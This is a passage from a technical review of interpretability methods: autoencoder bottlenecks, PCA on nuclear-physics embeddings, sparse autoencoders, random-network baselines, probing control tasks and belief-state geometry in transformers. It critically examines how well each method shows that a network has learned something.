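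A follow-up, *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks* (2023), compares the latent variables with how each halo grew over time. This comparison is more demanding because the network's task was to predict the profile, and a link to the halo's history connects the representation to the process that produced the data. Such a link is still a correlation. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from a limited sample. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) presents an estimator for this purpose and applies it to the halo network.

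### When the layer is wider than necessary

Researchers seldom know the right width in advance. In a beta-VAE, a surplus latent variable usually does no harm, because storing information in it adds to the loss without improving the reconstruction enough to compensate. Its distribution stays at mean 0 and variance 1 for every input. Schwarz and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since the number of active variables indicates how many are needed to describe the data. Researchers can identify the inactive ones by their KL term or by how little their means vary. SciNet and the halo network both have inactive latent variables.

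A plain autoencoder has no such penalty. Vijayarangan and colleagues cite a finding that a small bottleneck layer compresses the input but a large one does not. With a large layer, the number of latent variables that vary therefore doesn't indicate the structure of the data.

Extra width was a clear advantage in the pendulum study. Martini and colleagues repeated the training with eight latent variables and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the learned representation, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe locally the set of points it occupies. Two estimators that allow for curvature gave values of about two. The representation therefore occupied a curved two-dimensional surface within the eight-dimensional latent space, and the extra dimensions did not add spurious structure. PCA would have been misleading, because the first two principal components held about 90% of the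 variance but a plot of them did not show the correct arrangement of the pendulum's states.

Training was also much more reliable. The table gives the error, in degrees, of a probe that predicts the angle, over ten training runs at each width. The probe is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units.

| Width of the layer | Lowest error | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 13.49 | 16.14 |
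| 8 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

At width two, the best run is about as good as those at width eight, but the average run is off by more than 13°, so some runs must have failed badly. Martini and colleagues' main results at width two come from the best of ten runs. They chose it by its mutual information on held-out videos, which doesn't require knowing the true angle, so the same selection would be possible for a system that nobody understands yet. The tidy ring is therefore a best case, and a single run should not be expected to produce it. Somebody who trained one network at width two and found no trace of the angle could easily conclude that a bottleneck cannot recover it, when only that training run had failed. Martini and colleagues suggest making the layer wider than necessary and measuring the intrinsic dimension afterwards, which looks like the better procedure on these numbers.

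## Features extracted from a trained network

Most networks that people want to check have no narrow layer, so researchers have to extract features from their representations after training. They mostly use principal components or sparse autoencoders. Both methods nearly always find some features, so researchers need to compare the result with what they would get from a network that had learned nothing.

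### Principal components in nuclear physics

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei. Physicists already have good theories of nuclei for comparison. The network received the number of protons $Z$, the number of neutrons $N$, and the name of a property, such as the radius of the nucleus or its binding energy (the energy it takes to pull the nucleus apart). The data covered 3,363 nuclei.

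The network represented each value of $Z$ and $N$ by its own vector, called an embedding, rather than as a quantity. Before training, nothing in the network indicated that 51 protons is one more than 50. Training adjusted these vectors along with the other parameters.

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the number $i$, and $\bar e$ the average of all $M$ embeddings. The first principal component is the unit vector $u$ that maximizes

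$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(u \cdot (e_i - \bar e)\bigr)^2.$$

Each later principal component maximizes variance among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. Keeping three components reduces each embedding to three coordinates. When Kitouni and colleagues plotted these coordinates, the numbers lay along a helix and increased along its axis, with even numbers of protons separated from odd ones. The helix appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy.

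Physicists have had an approximate formula for binding energy since 1935, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With $A = N + Z$, it is

$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z).$$

The terms stand for the drop's volume, its surface, the electrical repulsion between protons, the energy penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and a pairing effect that depends on whether $N$ and $Z$ are even or odd. A network trained on values from this formula instead of measurements developed a similar helix.

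Principal components can mislead, because smooth data with no oscillation sometimes produce wave-like components. Kitouni and colleagues checked this by setting all but a few components to zero and running the rest of the network, and the predictions kept most of their accuracy. This shows that the remaining components contain most of the information used for accurate predictions, but not that their shape has a physical meaning. They got better evidence of a physical meaning by fitting a helix to the points and changing its dimensions. Lengthening the helix shifted the predictions by a constant, which they compare to the volume term. Widening it sharpened the downward curves in predicted binding energy, probably through the term for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.

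They also used cosine similarity to compare the principal components of the last hidden layer with the terms of the liquid-drop formula. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. One component resembled the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that the formula lacks but a later theory, the shell model, predicts.

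Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. If mass numbers were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the cosine similarity between $A$ and $A^{2/3}$ would be about 0.99, so a component that resembles the volume term resembles the surface term almost equally well. Nearly anything that rises steadily with the size of the nucleus would also resemble both. The staircase is a much more specific pattern, so its match is stronger evidence, although Kitouni and colleagues compared many components with many terms and showed the visually compelling pairs. In the main text they claim to have found "hints" of the shell model, but in their impact statement they say that the machine has learned it, which one matching component is not enough to show.

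A comparison between networks gives the best evidence that the structure is related to learning. Kitouni and colleagues varied the share of nuclei used for training from 10% to 90%. All the networks fitted their training data very closely, but those with well-ordered embeddings, and with even and odd numbers further apart, made smaller errors on new nuclei. The degree of order did not correlate with training error. The networks that fitted their data without generalizing serve as a null model, and they had less of the structure.

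### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components lie at right angles to one another, so a layer can't have more of them than it has units. That is a problem if the network represents more concepts than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, it can do so by giving each concept its own direction and relying on the fact that only a few concepts are present at a time. An activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries is then a sum

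$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where the $f_j$ are the directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of the original one, that tries to recover this sum. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

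Here $f$ is a function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$ that sets many entries to zero. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the corresponding entry of $z$ gives its strength in a particular input. A direction together with the inputs that activate it is an SAE feature. Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much the SAE gives up in reconstruction to keep that sum small. Other designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a feature counts as active.

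The loss favors short descriptions of the activations, which may not use the network's own variables. Suppose a network represents an object's shape and location along perpendicular unit-length directions, and both are always present together with strength 1 in the SAE's training data. Two features, one for each direction, would reconstruct the activation perfectly with a penalty of $2\lambda$. One unit-length feature halfway between them would also reconstruct it perfectly, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The loss therefore favors merging the target structure and the shortcut into one feature, even though the network represents them separately.

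### Automatic descriptions and scores

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model reads up to 15 passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate copy of the model receives the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

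In a variant called fuzzing, each passage has some words marked, either ones that activate the feature or others, and the language model judges whether the marked words fit the description. The usual score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

A high score means that the feature's activity is easy to describe in words, but the network may not have had to learn anything to produce it. For example, a feature that is active whenever the word "papers" occurs is very easy to describe, but it only reflects a word that was already in the input.

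### The same scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores detect learning. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models are transformers, the usual design for language models, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and start with an embedding for each. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions:

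- the trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix;
- the same randomized model with the trained embeddings left in place;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

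The scores cover 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while those of the control were near chance. The quality of the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations also differed far less between the trained and randomized versions than between either and the control. The pattern was similar for SAEs trained on ten times as much text and for larger and smaller SAEs. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very few features were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their features had about the same fuzzing scores as those of the other SAEs.

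The control is important because it shows what the scores do detect. They fall to chance when words lose their consistent embeddings, so they respond to the presence of text in the activations. As in the BERT experiment, random weights preserve that information. If the input to a layer is $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$ and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j (W f_j),$$

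which has new directions but exactly the same strengths. An SAE can recover a feature for a particular word from $Wx$ much as it would from $x$. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks with nonlinear functions make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The features look largely consistent with this explanation. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the spelling of "trainers" regardless of its meaning, and was active on the word in passages about tennis coaches, training simulators and sports shoes.

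To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages in which a feature was most active and worked out what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models, but in the randomized models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

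High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, however, because the control also had consistently high entropy. Its features responded to an unrelated mixture of tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many tokens and also fitted their descriptions. In the randomized models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description fitted. Counting the features that score well on both measures would therefore be a better check than averaging either. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary and say that it does not directly measure how abstract a feature is. They also leave open the possibility that SAEs find something extra in trained models, and claim only that the average scores fail to show it.

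### Random parts in the SAE

Heap and colleagues randomized the network and trained the SAE as usual. Korznikov and colleagues tested the SAE itself, beginning with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and the correct number to use for each vector.

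When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But they recovered almost none of the 3,200 true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

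A rough calculation makes the failures less surprising. Twenty directions picked at random in 100 dimensions capture, on average, 20% of a vector's squared length. An SAE can pick whichever 20 of its 3,200 directions suit a given vector, so it can fit the vector far better than that even if none of its directions is a true one. An encoder that picked the right 20 true directions could have reconstructed these vectors perfectly. The score of 0.67 was therefore well short of the best possible score, which nobody knows for real activations.

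When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in practice, explained variance was about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other SAEs only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may therefore miss most of the rare concepts.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They compared ordinary SAEs of 73,728 features with three handicapped versions:

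- *Frozen decoder:* the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when each is active.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* the directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions.
- *Frozen encoder:* random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They used four measures. The first two were explained variance and the description score. For the third, they chose the single feature that best separated texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measured how well a probe could predict the property from that feature. The fourth was causal editing. To change where the model places Paris, for example, they replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing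 its other answers about Paris, such as that people there speak French. The table gives three of the measures for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
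| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 on the description score, and the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their summary, the baselines score 0.79 against the trained SAEs' 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does as well as the trained SAE on both measures. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. If there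 were no real differences, only one or two significant results would be expected in each set of 30.

The soft-frozen decoder can also move partway toward true features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $w$ is almost at right angles to any given true feature $f$, but the rule allows the SAE to move it to $0.8w + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with $f$. The encoder can learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a direction coming within reach of an arbitrary feature is practically zero. That is correct for an exact match, but an inexact direction can still be useful. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so the freedom to move explains only part of the result.

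Description scores depend on what activates a feature, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the appropriate null model for them. The trained SAE clearly outperformed it. For probing, however, the gaps are small. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will track almost any common property by chance.

These results don't show that Gemma has learned nothing, because every SAE in the comparison received activations from the trained model, and even a random direction can pick up learned information. Heap and colleagues' comparison gives evidence about whether training the network produced a feature, while this one concerns whether the SAE's directions are the network's own variables. Claiming that a network has learned a concept and represents it along a particular direction requires both kinds of evidence.

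The TopK result remains puzzling. On Gemma, handicapped TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as the full version, and Korznikov and colleagues take this to suggest that TopK's success on artificial data was an artifact of the simple setup. But they also argue that these scores can't show whether an SAE recovers true features, so the scores can't show that TopK fails to do so. TopK again did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average similarity between true features and their nearest learned ones was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

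### Where trained networks did better

Some comparisons have clearly favored trained networks over random ones. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, so sparse structure in the input already corresponds to meaning. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) need not be rare, and no single symbol stands for it.

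What researchers test for probably matters as well. Karvonen and colleagues could look for facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. To represent this, a network has to combine information from several moves, including any capture of the knight. Random weights preserve the individual moves but are unlikely to combine them in the right way. By contrast, a feature can get a good description score for any pattern that a language model can put into words, including the occurrence of a single token. If this is right, random networks should also do badly in language when researchers test for a specific fact that no single word reveals.

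Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, where the randomized versions scored relatively low, but it narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that features become more specific in larger SAEs. Vocabulary size may also be a factor. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With 64 features per unit, the SAE has about 33,000 features for the smallest model and about 262,000 for the largest. Only the larger SAE has enough features to give every token its own, and single-token features are the ones that score well in random networks.

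### Agreement between SAEs

If SAE features are the network's own variables, a second SAE trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues list this among several signs that SAEs depend heavily on their starting weights and settings.

The explained variance of the fully trained BatchTopK SAE on Gemma varied by only about 0.001 across three random starts. Different sets of directions can evidently reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a stable score is no reason to think the features are stable.

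Anyone making a claim about a particular feature should at least train several SAEs and check that the feature recurs. As with the airfoil autoencoders, agreement would only rule out an accident of one training run. Several SAEs could easily find the same features for common single tokens even in a network with random weights.

### Findings as statistical tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general remedy, which is to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions $q$ about a network $\mathcal{C}$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ measures the difference between two answers, the expected error is

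$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D(q(\mathcal{C}), S_e(q))\bigr].$$

For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an explanation is a set of directions together with an encoder. A question is "what is the activation for this input?", and the error is the squared distance between the SAE's reconstruction and the actual activation.

Even the best explanation may have a large error if the allowed set contains no good one. Several incompatible explanations may also have equally small errors. The proposal calls such a task non-identifiable and describes this as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind won't solve it. In the earlier shape and location example, two separate features and one merged feature both reconstruct every training activation perfectly. Adding inputs where shape and location vary independently would distinguish the two explanations, since the merged feature alone can't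 reconstruct a picture that has one without the other. More generally, the proposal recommends allowing fewer explanations or asking more varied questions, and reporting all the explanations if several still fit.

The simplest part of the proposal is a test against randomized networks. Let $s$ be the score of a finding on the trained network, and $s_1, \dots, s_B$ the scores that the same procedure gives on $B$ randomized ones. The usual p-value for such a test is

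$$p = \frac{1 + \text{the number of } s_b \text{ with } s_b \ge s}{B + 1}.$$

If one of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, $p = 2/21 \approx 0.10$, so the finding is not significant at the usual 5% level. For probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

A p-value indicates whether a difference exists but gives little information about its size. The trained SAEs on Gemma were significantly better than the handicapped ones in most comparisons, but an advantage of 0.03 in probing accuracy would be weak evidence that the SAE had found the model's concepts. The gap between the trained and random scores therefore matters as much as the p-value.

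One objection to the proposal is that better methods will remove the need for statistics. The proposal's answer is that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical. Another objection comes from researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm and want to find it. The answer is that they too need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That seems right, provided that researchers test any interesting feature they find this way on new data before making a claim about it.

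### Whether parts of a network represent anything

Some philosophers doubt that looking for meaningful parts in a network is a sensible way to learn about the world. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) compare two models of students' grades in Portuguese schools. A linear model predicts a mathematics grade, out of 20, as $10.46 + 0.77x$, where $x$ is the student's grade in Portuguese minus the average. Here 10.46 is the prediction for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades. A neural network given more information about each student reduced the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights has a meaning of this kind.

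Some researchers argue that only the network as a whole represents the phenomenon, not its individual units. Single units often respond to unrelated things (one unit in an image network responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees), and changing a unit generally does not affect the prediction in the way its apparent meaning would suggest. They recommend studying the behavior of the whole model instead, such as how a predicted grade varies with one input, given realistic values of the others. If the model predicts well, this provides information about the data, but without further assumptions it reveals only associations, which may include shortcuts.

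Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly concludes that there is no good reason to believe that units or layers represent particular aspects of the world. His argument starts from how networks learn. If every unit takes part in representing everything, a change to one weight alters what all the others contribute, and so does retraining with one more example. The content of an individual unit is then largely an accident of training. He also argues that it is circular to assume that layers contain concepts and then interpret each pattern as one of them. He concludes that networks are better thought of as highly idealized models.

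This is a strong argument against reading meaning into single units. It is weaker against directions, since a direction can involve every unit and persist when each unit's contribution changes. The nuclear-physics helix is such a pattern. Duede also limits his conclusion to what is justified in general. He allows that a particular interpretation could be sound if the reasons for it don't already assume that networks have meaningful parts. Kitouni and colleagues have such reasons, because altering the helix changed the predictions in ways they could relate to the formula, and networks that generalized badly had less orderly embeddings. A high description score for an SAE feature is not enough by itself, since networks with random weights also produce features with high scores.

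## Probes and interventions for a known variable

Researchers who can name a variable in advance can train a probe to predict it from a layer's activations, instead of extracting features first and then working out what they mean. An accurate probe shows that the layer carries information about the variable, but not that the network learned it. The layer may just be passing on information from the input, or the probe may have learned to compute the variable during its own training. Even information that the network did learn may have no effect on its output.

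### Linear probes

The simplest probe is linear. For a variable with several possible values, it computes

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$ and leaves the network alone. A linear probe can succeed only if flat boundaries separate the activations for different values. If the variable is a number, such as an angle, the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

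Other probes have hidden layers of their own, which makes it harder to tell whether their accuracy comes from the representation or from the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, if a layer only copied the pixels of a photograph, a large probe on that layer would itself be an image classifier and could recognize dogs.

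Even a linear probe can learn part of a task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that identifies the word from its vector and memorizes its usual tag will score well, even if the vector contains no information about grammar.

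### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for prepositions, it counts as a preposition everywhere. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because they did not exist during its training. A probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

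$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent. The restricted probes have low-rank weight matrices or a much smaller hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
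| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally good at the real task. But the unrestricted probe with a hidden layer also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so its 97.3% on the real tags is little evidence about ELMo. Restricting it lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points and removes much of its ability to memorize. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but here it lowered this probe's selectivity to 4.1.

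*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes the property. This claim is too strong if "encodes" means that the network learned the property. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained layer that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. The figures are for linear probes, with the accuracy on random tags calculated by subtraction.

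| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer of ELMo | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer of ELMo | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The untrained layer had learned nothing about how words combine in sentences, yet its selectivity of 20.6 would look respectable without a comparison. ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe on it has to rely more on what ELMo learned from context. The selectivity figures fit that explanation, but both the control task and the untrained layer are needed to show this.

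The table also bears on a later dispute about control tasks, which assume that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing a method that reads out a property by prompting the language model. The method got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the doubt. The same kind of linear probe's accuracy on random tags ranges from 65.2% to 75.7% across layers, so selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe.

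In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal probe for the control task memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for any word it hasn't seen. The control therefore measures only one shortcut, memorizing words, and a researcher who suspects a different one needs a different control.

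In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. In the main analysis, all 50 probes did better than the shuffled control, so they had picked up something besides position. The average advantage was 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

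### Description-length probing

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This lets them avoid a separate control task. One way to count the bits is to use a prequential code based on the probe's predictions.

Memorization takes many bits under this measure. Suppose that a text contains 10,000 distinct words and that each is assigned one of 45 tags uniformly at random. Encoding the tag for the first occurrence of each word then takes about $\log_2 45 \approx 5.5$ bits on average, however flexible the probe is, so the total is at least about 55,000 bits. With real tags, the total is smaller because a probe that has learned what the vectors for nouns have in common can often predict the tag of a word it has never seen.

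Voita and Titov say that this removes the need to tune the probe's size, and they used a default probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. A short code still doesn't show where the information came from. If an untrained network gives an equally short code, the input or the architecture was enough to produce it.

### Networks trained on random labels

A network trained on random labels is a stricter null model than one with random weights. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) trained an image network on photographs of textures, once with the true labels and once with every label randomized. They then used linear regression to predict simple properties of each picture from an intermediate layer's activations. The table gives the mean squared error on 376 data points held out from the regression. Energy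 and correlation are texture statistics.

| Network | Cyan | Orange | Energy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Trained on random labels | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Trained on true labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

For two of the four properties, the regression was more accurate on the network trained on random labels than on the one trained on true labels. Training on random labels greatly improved the regression's accuracy over random weights, even though the network had only memorized its labels and learned no general rule for them. A researcher who had tested only random weights and the network trained on true labels might have taken the same large improvement as evidence of a general rule.

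The errors for random weights are suspiciously large. The color measures are shares of pixels, between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25. If Graziani and colleagues rescaled the shares to have a variance of 1, guessing the average would give an error of about 1. An error of 200,000 probably means that the regression went wrong, so it is poor evidence that the random network had lost the color information.

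Graziani and colleagues infer that memorizing networks learn simple properties, such as color, because these help them classify the images. That may be right, though a layer could also preserve color without the network needing it. They also trained networks with six hidden layers on handwritten digits, randomizing the labels to varying degrees, and probed each layer for the digit's area. Randomizing more of the labels made no difference to the probe's accuracy in the first layer but reduced it in later layers, and the reduction was larger in deeper layers. A probe for a simple property is thus nearly useless for detecting memorization in an early layer, but may do better in a late one.

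### Beliefs about a hidden process

Researchers usually don't know exactly what a network should represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose data for which they could calculate this. They generated sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one token (A, B or C) at each step.

The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other tokens with probability 0.075 each. For every token there is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, moves to state $j$ and emits that token. For A, this is

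$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand matrix contains the probabilities of moving between states, and the right-hand matrix contains the probability that each new state emits an A. For example, the top left entry of the product is $0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$.

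Somebody who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the state, but can assign a probability to each one. Let the row vector $\eta$ contain these three probabilities, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. After a token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$. An observer starts with $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. After an A, the belief state is $(0.85, 0.075, 0.075)$, and after a second A it is about $(0.975, 0.013, 0.013)$. If the second token is a B instead, it is about $(0.36, 0.59, 0.05)$. The order matters, because B followed by A gives $(0.59, 0.36, 0.05)$. An observer who only counted tokens would miss this.

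Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Updating on a token shrinks the whole triangle to a smaller one, shifted toward that token's corner. There are nine smaller triangles after two tokens and 27 after three, and the belief states an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. This is a very specific prediction, whereas many formulas would fit the rising trends in the nuclear-physics example.

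Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token. It had four layers and a context of at most ten tokens, and never received the hidden states or the belief states. For each possible input, they recorded the 64 activations in the final residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They then looked for the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that minimize

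$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation vector for input $i$ and $b_i$ is the ideal belief state. This is a linear probe for the belief state. When they plotted its predictions, the points closely reproduced the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might seem able to produce any picture one asks for. But $W$ and $c$ contain only $3 \times 64 + 3 = 195$ numbers, while there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different sequences of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues also ran several controls:

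- They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%.
- They shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which keeps the fractal as a target but breaks its connection with the tokens. The regression then mapped every input to the center of the triangle.
- They repeated the analysis at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

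The shuffled control is equivalent to a control task, and it rules out the possibility that the fractal came from the probe alone. The early checkpoints make it unlikely that the architecture alone produced the fractal.

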